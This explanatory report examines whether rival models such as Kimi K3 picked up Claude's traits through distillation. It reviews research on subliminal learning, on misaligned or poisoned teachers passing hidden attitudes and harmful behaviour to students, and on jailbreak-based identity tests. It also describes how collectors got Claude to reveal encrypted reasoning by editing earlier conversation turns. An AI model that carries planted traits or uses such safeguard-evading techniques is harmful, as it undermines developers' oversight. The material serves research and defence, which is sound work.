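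Soon after Kimi K3's release, one tester found it strangely weak at security tasks for a model that programs so well. One conjecture, also uncertain, is that this weakness comes from Claude Fable's refusals. Fable refuses many security tasks, so if Moonshot trained K3 largely on Fable's answers, the data would have contained few good examples of such work.

The idea is plausible, but testing it would require looking at how K3 fails. K3 should decline security tasks if it copied Fable's refusals, and try them but do badly if it saw too few examples. Moonshot could also have left security out of its own training, which would lead to the same poor attempts without any teacher. It is also uncertain whether K3 is weak at security. K3 matched GPT-5.5 on another tester's private benchmark, and it got nearly everything right on an older public test that leading models had already mastered. Anthropic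 also reported that skill at cyberattacks can spread without many examples of it, which counts against the idea.

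## Whether unstated and planted preferences come across

If Kimi K3 copied refusals from Claude, someone could find them by reading the answers Moonshot collected. In subliminal learning, however, the data shows no sign of the trait the student model picks up. If this happened between rival companies' models, a developer could read every answer it had collected and still not know which traits its model would pick up.

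### Owls and number sequences

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect using a teacher model that was told to love owls. The researchers had the teacher continue lists of numbers, which gave answers like "(285, 574, 384, …)", and threw out any that didn't fit a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers. The copy had never seen the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than before fine-tuning.

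The full study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time. They served as a control because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change which animals a model names.

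Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. A misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers its developers would not want, wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on these lists still gave harmful answers. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

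Cloud and colleagues checked whether hints of the trait had slipped past the filters by asking language models to classify the data, showing models many examples at once in a prompt, and reading a large number of examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. Their best evidence against such hints is that number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. If the lists had contained an overlooked reference to owls, Qwen should have been able to learn from it too.

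The transfer also failed between most of the GPT models. It did work between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights).

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change a little. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards matching any of the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

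A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose that learning to love owls raised the teacher's weight A by 1 and its weight B by 2. Suppose also that the number the model writes rises by 0.5 for each unit of A and by 0.1 for each unit of B. The teacher's number is then 0.7 higher than the student's. Training reduces this gap by changing each weight in proportion to its influence on the number:

> change in A: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
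>
> change in B: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

Both of the student's weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did. If B mainly affects what the model writes about animals, learning to predict a number has slightly increased the student's preference for owls.

For a real network, let *d* be the teacher's change in weights and *J* a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. To a first approximation:

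> student's step = small constant × JᵀJd
>
> overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change = small constant × |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. It stays where it is only if the teacher's change makes no difference to the outputs in the data. If the two models started from different weights, the student's *J* would differ from the teacher's, so the formula would not contain a square and the overlap could be negative.

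The guarantee covers the change as a whole, but not each habit separately. If B had fallen by 2 in the teacher, the teacher's number would have been 0.3 higher, and B would have risen slightly in the student even though the student still moved closer to the teacher overall.

The theorem also covers only a single step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits in the usual way. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, but it still recognised 55 percent of digits on average, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

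At each step, the researchers compared the direction that helped the student match the extra outputs with the direction that would help it recognise digits. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the overlap was positive in 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent, so the overlap was responsible for the whole effect.

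Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, ran similar tests and varied how closely the student's starting weights resembled the teacher's. The more similar the two networks' internal representations became, the more accurate the student tended to be (a correlation of 0.98). Nearly identical starting weights may therefore be enough for transfer, which would fit the exception for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

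### A replication on three open models

In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. OpenAI no longer offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models, so the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. They also tried preferences for actors and politicians, and had teachers write chess moves instead of numbers. Each student learned from 10,000 answers.

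The original result replicated in Qwen, and the effect also appeared with preferences for people and with chess moves as training data. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the control student. Chess moves generally had a weaker effect than numbers. The researchers didn't check whether the moves were legal, and many weren't, so noise in the data may explain part of the difference.

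But the effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any preference or task. Even Qwen became less likely to name the elephant, dog or tiger after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred that animal. The researchers don't know why Ministral was barely affected, and they tested only one small model from each company, so the result may not hold for these companies' other models.

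Two other findings make the effect harder to explain as a code hidden in the numbers. Single digits conveyed the teacher's preference better than three-digit numbers, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected them to leave the teacher less room to do so. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

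Training also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that properly answered the question about a favourite animal, from about 99 percent to about 50 percent. Many of the remaining replies showed the preference in some other form.

### What the student learns from the numbers

One proposed mechanism is *token entanglement*. A model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens together, so raising the probability of one can raise that of an unrelated one. If "087" and "owl" were linked this way, a teacher told to love owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to write "owl".

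Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, point out two problems with this idea. First, when Simon Schrodi and co-authors removed the entangled tokens from the training data, in a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, the preference still came across. Second, the idea predicts that a student of a cat-loving teacher would just say "cat" more often, even when asked for its least favourite animal, but the student never answers "cat" to that question.

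Schrodi and co-authors traced the effect to a small number of *divergence tokens* instead. At most places in a list, a teacher with a preference for owls and one with a preference for cats would write the same next number. Divergence tokens occur at the few places where they would write different ones. This finding locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how a student gets from a few unusual numbers to a preference for owls.

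Blank and colleagues think the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that pushes a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activity. Telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. The student had learned a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the student's new preference. They acknowledge that some of the effect has another cause.

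If this account is right, training on numbers shouldn't make a model favour an animal when adding that animal's vector doesn't. Blank and colleagues found that this held for all four animals whose vectors had no effect on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs). The account also explains why the weights matter. The vector for "loves owls" changes which numbers a model writes, but the changes differ between models, so another model that learns them doesn't come to favour owls.

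Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, describe how the push builds up during training. For each number list, they define a *preference gap*:

> preference gap = log P(list | told to love owls) − average log P(list | neutral instructions)

A list has a positive gap if a model is more likely to write it when told to love owls. Any one list can have a negative gap, but the average over the teacher's lists can't be negative. The signal can still be weak. For example, suppose the teacher has a 55 percent chance of writing a 7 at some point in a list, instead of 50 percent. The average gap for that choice is 0.005, while the gap varies by about 0.1 from one choice to the next, twenty times as much. But over 100,000 such choices, the total gap is about 500 and the random variation is only about 32.

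The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. A single example's gap hardly predicted how far training on it would move a student towards the trait (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85.

Divergence tokens, steering vectors and gradual drift are compatible explanations, since training on the divergence tokens could gradually build the steering vector. Entanglement may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation if the effect persists without the entangled tokens.

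### How much data and what kind of training

When a preference leaves only a weak signal in the teacher's text, a student needs a lot of that text to pick it up. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on number lists from teachers with 16 different favourite animals. With 1,000 lists, the right animal stood out in only two of the 16 cases. For example, a teacher that preferred tigers tended to produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 lists, the right animal stood out in 14 cases. Repeating the same lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

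The researchers found the same trend with a teacher told to be evil. Its students gave unsafe answers to 11 percent of test questions after training on 10,000 number lists and 34 percent after 40,000, compared with 2 percent in the control. A developer who trains a model on a small sample of a dataset may therefore miss a problem that appears after training on the full set.

The student needs much less data if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher a known steering vector and measured how well a student recovered it. A few hundred lists of numbers were enough for an almost perfect match when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each number. With only the numbers, the match was still well short of that after tens of thousands of lists.

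They attribute the difference to sampling noise. Some parts of the vector barely affect which numbers the teacher writes, so to recover them the student has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the randomness of the sampled numbers. Companies that collect a rival's answers are in the same position as the student that sees only the numbers.

The fine-tuning method also matters, though the results conflict. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. The paper also reports that Qwen kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the added weights were switched on only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the text it was reading. The preference disappeared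 when they were switched on everywhere except there. The student had apparently attached the preference to its own name.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports part of this argument. Transfer weakened steadily as LoRA changed the model in more directions, and disappeared when all the weights were trained on about 26,000 examples. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found transfer when training all the weights, using a teacher given its trait by an added vector. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it in small models with plain gradient descent but not with the more common AdamW, whereas Blank and colleagues had found that plain gradient descent prevented it. The outcome probably depends on the teacher, the training settings and the amount of data, so calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is too strong. Even so, a company that trains all of a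 model's weights may see less subliminal learning than most of these experiments suggest.

### Tests between different models

Liu and colleagues tested transfer between model families under favourable conditions. Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers each wrote 40,000 number lists. Each student ranked a teacher's lists by preference gap, then trained on the top 10,000. The table shows how often the students named the owl as their favourite animal.

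| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Qwen and Llama named the owl about 1 percent of the time without any training, so they learned little or nothing from numbers generated by other model families. Harmful behaviour followed the same pattern. After training on numbers from a misaligned Qwen teacher, a Qwen student gave harmful answers 45 percent of the time, while a Llama or Gemma student did so less than 1 percent of the time.

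Larger datasets may allow some traits to transfer between model families. Dong and colleagues found weak and noisy transfer of animal and plant preferences between families, which grew with the amount of data. They also told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, then trained a Gemma student on data that contained none of these names and was unrelated to identity. Each assigned name eventually ranked first by how strongly the student favoured it, which took 100,000 examples for Claude and GPT.

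A ranking doesn't show what the student would say in an ordinary conversation, and the researchers don't know why names transferred so well. But the Gemma student came to favour the name Claude without training on any text Claude had written, so when a model gives the wrong name, that doesn't necessarily mean it learned from the model it names.

### A planted attitude that crosses families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues got much stronger transfer between model families in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026). They were studying data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to give a model a behaviour that its developer doesn't want. Their teachers were favourable to Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The students learned from the teachers' short answers to everyday requests, and those answers didn't openly refer to the subject.

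GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, picked up attitudes planted with a Gemma 3 teacher. In later tests, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 did too. They named Reagan as their favourite in 74 and 96 percent of answers respectively, while controls trained on ordinary short answers never did. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject as its favourite after learning from the Gemma teacher's answers. In one version, the researchers removed a random tenth of the answers as a baseline. In the others, they either removed answers that a judge model found suspicious when told exactly what to look for, or had another model reword every answer.

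| Subject | Random tenth removed | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be chance. The attitude clearly persisted despite the judge in all four cases, and rewording weakened it but did not remove it, except perhaps for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences. The most successful was a classifier trained on examples of the planted data, which no real developer would have. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, the classifier stopped the transfer for Stalin but not for the other three.

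The effect depended on the share of planted answers in the data rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a story, passed on the attitude much better than answers to narrower questions. The strength of the effect varied unpredictably across the 30 public figures the researchers tried, although larger students were generally more susceptible. GPT-4.1 failed to write data that passed on a liking for Stalin, perhaps because its own training made it resist the role.

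The models didn't share weights, so they must have had something else in common. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so subtle choices of wording and framing point all of them to the same subject. In the pro-British data, for example, a request for things people forget when planning a party got the answer "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would write "trash bags", as the rewording model did. The informed judge caught that answer, but similar, fainter hints could remain in thousands of others.

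This explanation fits the results for open-ended requests, which give a teacher more freedom in how it writes. It fits less well with another of the researchers' experiments, in which a steering vector made a teacher praise the subject openly. Students trained on those answers usually adopted the attitude less than 20 percent of the time, which the researchers call confusing. Nobody has yet identified the features that carry the attitude.

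Some independent evidence suggests that hidden traits can cross model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes tests with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers from a public dataset. Training on a chosen subset made several different models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset did.

### Opinions that the answers state

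A teacher can also express a planted preference openly. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for an invented company, Gibble, in a teacher. When asked to summarise a review of a glass that had broken and cut the customer's feet, a model with this bias described the fault and then recommended alternatives from "Gibble Shopping".

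Of the teacher's 10,000 training examples, 50 contained the advertising. The student then learned from the teacher's answers on ten kinds of task. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the planted bias, both on those tasks and on others that neither model had trained on. The top row shows the main experiment. Models without the planted examples never mentioned Gibble.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, distilled tasks | Student, distilled tasks | Teacher, unseen tasks | Student, unseen tasks |
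|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 69.2% | 73.6% | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 63.2% | 74.2% | 1.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 69.4% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 70.8% | 79.4% | 4.4% | 44.8% |

On the distilled tasks, the student's increase in the main experiment is small compared with the variation between runs (about 4 or 5 points), but the students advertised more than their teachers in all four pairings. The spread to unseen tasks is much clearer. The student probably learned advertising as a general rule because it was far more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's. It appeared in 0.5 percent of the teacher's training data but in roughly 69 percent of the answers the student learned from, or about 3,500 examples across ten tasks.

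The bias spread more widely in the two mixed pairings than within either family, so sharing a family gave no advantage. The bias also didn't have to be a fixed word. When a request for a children's poem gave no location, one teacher set the poem in the United States 76 percent of the time, and its student did so 89 percent of the time. That test trained all of the models' weights, so LoRA can't be responsible for the result.

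A planted bias can also be narrow. In another version, the teacher advertised Gibble only when summarising product reviews, and did so in 69.4 percent of those summaries. Its student did so in 76.9 percent and never on other kinds of task, so testing it only on those would have missed the bias.

### What could pass from Claude to Kimi

The experiments show three ways a student model can pick up a preference, but only two are likely when rival companies built the teacher and student separately.

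| What carries the preference | What the two models must share | Could it pass from Claude to Kimi? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns specific to one model, as in the owl experiment | The same or nearly the same starting weights | Very unlikely |
| Recognisable wording and manner, as probably in Phantom Transfer | Similar associations from pretraining | Yes |
| Answers that state the opinion, as with Gibble | A common language | Yes, if the opinion is in the collected answers |

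Moonshot doesn't have Claude's weights, so Kimi can't have started from them. If Kimi shared an unusual preference of Claude's, the effect in the owl experiment would be a poor explanation. That effect is much more relevant inside a company such as Anthropic, which distils its own models and could pass an unnoticed fault from one version of Claude to the next. It also matters among the many developers who start from the same open model. For example, two competing startups that both build on Qwen2.5 have the same starting weights.

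A company training on a rival's answers should worry that preferences may transfer through the answers' recognisable style. Students can pick up a teacher's name this way, even when the name isn't in the data. Phantom Transfer suggests that an attitude can transfer in a similar way, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

The kind of answers companies collect may limit the effect. Reasoning, programming and agentic work, which Anthropic says its rivals mainly wanted, leave less room for distinctive word choices than a story or a letter. Moonshot's forwarded requests were probably more varied. Mixing in other text should also weaken the effect, if the proportion of training text that comes from the teacher matters more than the number of its answers.

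Behaviour that a teacher model rarely shows is harder to copy from its text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that refused requests only when the requests contained a hidden trigger. Student models picked up this behaviour weakly from the teachers' text and much more strongly from their output probabilities.

All these teachers also had an artificial preference that affected almost everything they wrote. Nobody tells Claude to love one animal or politician in every answer, and any preferences it has must compete with one another. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the one they mentioned second came across more weakly until they added more data. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate what a student would pick up from a similar number of ordinary answers. But the companies Anthropic accuses collected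 millions of answers, and in these experiments more data made faint preferences clearer.

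## How inheritance can be detected and limited

A developer that has trained a model on Claude's answers can easily hide the most obvious sign, which is the model calling itself Claude. It can replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the data, train the right name in afterwards, or put the name in a hidden prompt. Moonshot may have done something similar to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Because these fixes can leave the model's other traits unchanged, a test for distillation has to either circumvent them or measure something other than the name.

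### Jailbreaks and similar answers

One way to get round identity training is jailbreaking, which means using prompts that get past a model's training. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 50 prompts and used a program that kept rewriting them until they worked. GPT-4o mini then checked the replies for false statements about the model's identity. The table shows how often the attempts made a model claim to be another known model.

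| Model | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than assistants, but that can't be right, because each assistant has learned from everything its base model read and more. A better explanation for their result is that Alibaba and Meta taught the assistants their own names in post-training. The jailbreaks almost never got past Alibaba's training, yet in the August survey Qwen2.5 models often gave a wrong name when asked plainly in Korean or Spanish. A jailbreak test in one language can therefore miss wrong names that a simple question in another language would reveal.

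For the researchers' second measure, a judge model rated how closely each assistant's answers matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5 72B, which never gave a wrong name in the table, scored 4.14. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest score, 3.63, even though it gave a wrong name in 8.2 percent of attempts.

Overall, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 made the most suspicious statements about their identity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao made almost none. An earlier version of GPT-4o had the highest similarity score (4.24), just ahead of Qwen-Max (4.17), and Doubao (3.72) and Claude (3.74) were near the bottom. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models are highly distilled, except for Claude, Doubao and Gemini.

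The rankings are weak evidence for this. The main similarity test compared every model with GPT-4o, so a model that had learned mostly from Claude could look independent. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude when jailbroken, but the similarity score couldn't detect that. The jailbreak prompts may also have suggested some of the wrong names. DeepSeek V3 claimed a false identity in 25 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the researchers required the prompt to contain no identity words and the reply to contain some.

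Neither measure has a known false-alarm rate for detecting distillation. The researchers checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand and found that 96 to 100 percent of the replies it had flagged as claiming another identity did so. This shows how accurately the judge flags wrong names, but estimating how often the measures wrongly indicate distillation would require models that had certainly never learned from a rival, and the study had none. To validate the similarity score, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data itself, and its score on one set of requests rose from 3.55 to 4.22 between the first and third rounds. The model could have raised its score by memorising the answers. Both measures are attractive mainly because they need only a model's replies, which anyone with API access can collect.

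### Recognising an assistant by its style

Style is harder to remove than a name because it appears in every answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to the same requests. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right assistant 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

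Most of the signal that identifies a model is in its choice of words. With punctuation and formatting removed and the words in random order, a classifier still identified the source model with 88.9 percent accuracy. Another classifier, which saw only the formatting, with every piece of text replaced by "xxx", was 73.1 percent accurate. Telling four open models to write plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

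Sun and colleagues also trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then trained copies of one Qwen base model on answers from two different teachers, and a classifier could tell these students apart 98.9 percent of the time. Style therefore depends much more on the teacher than on the base model, as expected if students mainly copy style.

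If such a classifier attributed Kimi's answers to Claude, that wouldn't prove that Kimi learned from Claude, because the classifier has to choose from its list even if the true source isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when those models were left out. When ChatGPT was left out, the classifier attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model that learned from a large amount of synthetic data. Phi-4 can't have been the original teacher, because the ChatGPT model tested, GPT-4o, is older. A resemblance between two models doesn't show which one learned from the other, and they may also resemble each other because they had the same teacher.

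### Grammar as a clue to the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small and very old model, on answers from one of five open teacher models, then tried to identify the teacher. The tasks included summarising news, answering questions and following instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

Two obvious ways to identify a student model's teacher from its writing failed. The first was to pick the teacher that could best predict the student's text, but film summaries by Gemma's student were much less predictable to Gemma than those by other teachers' students. The second, measuring how much the students' and teachers' texts had in common, did little better than chance.

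Grammatical patterns worked modestly better than counts of words and short phrases, though not on every task. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old wooden bridge" becomes determiner, adjective, adjective, noun, and looked for the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' writing. A simple classifier using these patterns picked the right teacher for 51 to 71 percent of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. On the Alpaca instructions, it scored 55 percent, against 56 percent for word and phrase counts.

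An accuracy of 55 percent is of limited use. If the errors are spread evenly over the other four teachers, each gets about 11 percent, so a text attributed to one teacher is only about five times as likely to come from that teacher's student as from any one of the others'. Pooling many texts would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier regularly confused the same two teachers. The method also assumes the true teacher is among the candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that several teachers, or further training after distillation, could blur the patterns, and a company like Moonshot would probably use both.

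### Watermarks that survive in a student

A teacher's owner can do better by marking the text in advance. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested such a watermark in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. At each position, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the watermark makes the teacher more likely to choose its next token from that list. Because the list keeps changing, readers don't notice the watermark. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about 25 percent of ordinary text and a larger share of the teacher's.

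A student that learns from this text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens in the same places. Finding it takes a lot of text. For *N* tokens from a model that never saw the watermark:

> expected number of green tokens = 0.25 × N
>
> typical random variation = √(N × 0.25 × 0.75)

With 225,000 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 56,250, and the typical variation is about 205. An excess of roughly 880 green tokens would occur by chance only once in 100,000 tests, even though it raises the green share only from 25 to 25.4 percent. That difference is too small to detect in a single answer.

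In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama 1 student on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama 2 teacher, varying the share that was watermarked. The share needed to detect this training depended on what the teacher's owner could see.

| What the teacher's owner has | Share of watermarked data | Chance of a result this strong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and a record of the answers it collected | 1% | below 1 in 10³⁰ |
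| API access to the student and the same record | 1% | below 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| The student's weights only | 5% | below 1 in 100,000 |
| API access only | about 10% | below 1 in 100,000 |

The API tests required about 1.5 million tokens of the student's writing, or roughly 10,000 requests. Further training on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. In one test, the probability of getting such a result by chance rose from about 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸. The watermark had little effect on the student's average benchmark score.

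Ma and colleagues are more sceptical and say most API watermarks produce enough false alarms to give an accused company plausible deniability. Sander and colleagues found one cause of such errors. If they counted repeated token sequences more than once, or counted sequences already present in the prompt, the test could falsely detect the watermark with near certainty in models that had never seen it. Removing the repeats fixed this.

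A watermark would help with models like Kimi only if the teacher's owner had added it before the answers were collected. Sander and colleagues also describe a test for copying that needs no watermark. An owner with a record of the answers and the student's weights can check whether the student assigns unusually high probability to those exact answers. In their experiment, this gave very strong evidence of copying. Anthropic has records of the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, so it could in principle run this test on any Kimi model with public weights. A positive result would show that Kimi had trained on the answers, but not which habits it had picked up from them.

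### What a student's developer can do

A developer who wants a teacher's skill without its other traits needs to do more than delete the teacher's name from the data, since Olmo 3 learned to call itself Claude from answers that never mentioned Claude. Replacing the name with the student's may work slightly better because it leaves some correct introductions in the data, though coding and maths answers will contain very few.

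Training a model to give the right name works much better, as the finished Qwen models show. It works best as the last step, because later distillation can undo an identity that seemed secure, as training on Claude's answers did to the largest Qwen3.5 model.

Refusals are fairly easy to find and delete, as Hartford did for WizardLM, because assistants word them in similar ways. But a filter for refusals removes sensible ones as well as silly ones, so the developer then has to supply its own safeguards. A filter also can't catch an attitude that no answer states, and planted attitudes have survived much more careful filtering.

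Rewriting the answers goes further, since style seems to be the main reason a student adopts another model's name. An ordinary paraphrase may not change enough, though. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the five assistants' answers, a new classifier still identified the source 91.4 percent of the time. The figure was 91.8 percent after translation into Chinese and 58.1 percent after a one-paragraph summary. A student might learn less from the text than a classifier can find in it, but these results suggest that much of an assistant's style lies in what it mentions and in what order.

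The rewriting model also becomes a second teacher, so a developer who has GPT-4o mini reword Claude's answers trains the student on GPT-4o mini's phrasing. Having the student do the rewriting avoids this, and in *Shared SFT Lessons* it also passed on less of the intended trait.

Recording where each answer came from would make transfer possible to trace, though it wouldn't prevent it. A developer who knew which answers Claude had written could compare models trained with and without them, which outsiders can't do for Kimi. But the records can be wrong. Sander and colleagues point out that people paid to write training data sometimes use ChatGPT, so a file labelled "human" may contain a good deal of an assistant's writing. A style classifier could help check such files. Sun and colleagues' classifiers for open models scored at least 88 percent even on requests from datasets they hadn't trained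 on, though they would need human writing as an extra category. These methods don't help with web text in pretraining, because nobody knows who wrote most of the pages.

### What a teacher's owner can do

A teacher model's owner can try to keep its answers out of rivals' training data. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was looking for suspicious patterns in its traffic, sharing information with other companies, and checking new accounts more strictly. It also admitted that when it banned one account, another took its place. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to collect answers with those of ordinary customers. These early defences didn't stop the collection. Anthropic reported much larger totals in September, although they cover different companies and periods, and it may have become better at spotting collectors.

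On 12 October, Anthropic announced new measures against distillation, aimed mainly at the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. It focused on this reasoning because, in its own test, student models scored higher when trained on it than on summaries of it. Those trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

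Claude's interface encrypts this reasoning, but collectors had found a way round it. Anthropic explains on a help page that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing an earlier part of a conversation. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot make such changes with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A second defence, a classifier, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. 许 reports that the classifier mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

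Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests a fall of "around 90 to 99 percent" in the data distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise version, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. So the figure doesn't count ordinary answers or measure how capable or Claude-like the resulting student models are. The range is also wide, since ten times as much reasoning gets out after a 90 percent fall as after a 99 percent fall.

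Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some collectors have switched to methods it hasn't noticed, extraction has fallen by less than its count shows. The measures also don't affect what companies collected earlier, and according to 许, Anthropic has warned that attackers may turn to models with weaker protection.

For names and style, the figure matters even less, because customers still receive Claude's final answers. Even if Anthropic had cut Moonshot's 23 million exchanges by 99 percent, 230,000 would remain, far more than the 1,000 answers that led Olmo 3 to call itself Claude. The new defences may therefore limit what student models learn about reasoning but do little to stop them from picking up the names and style that first aroused suspicion.

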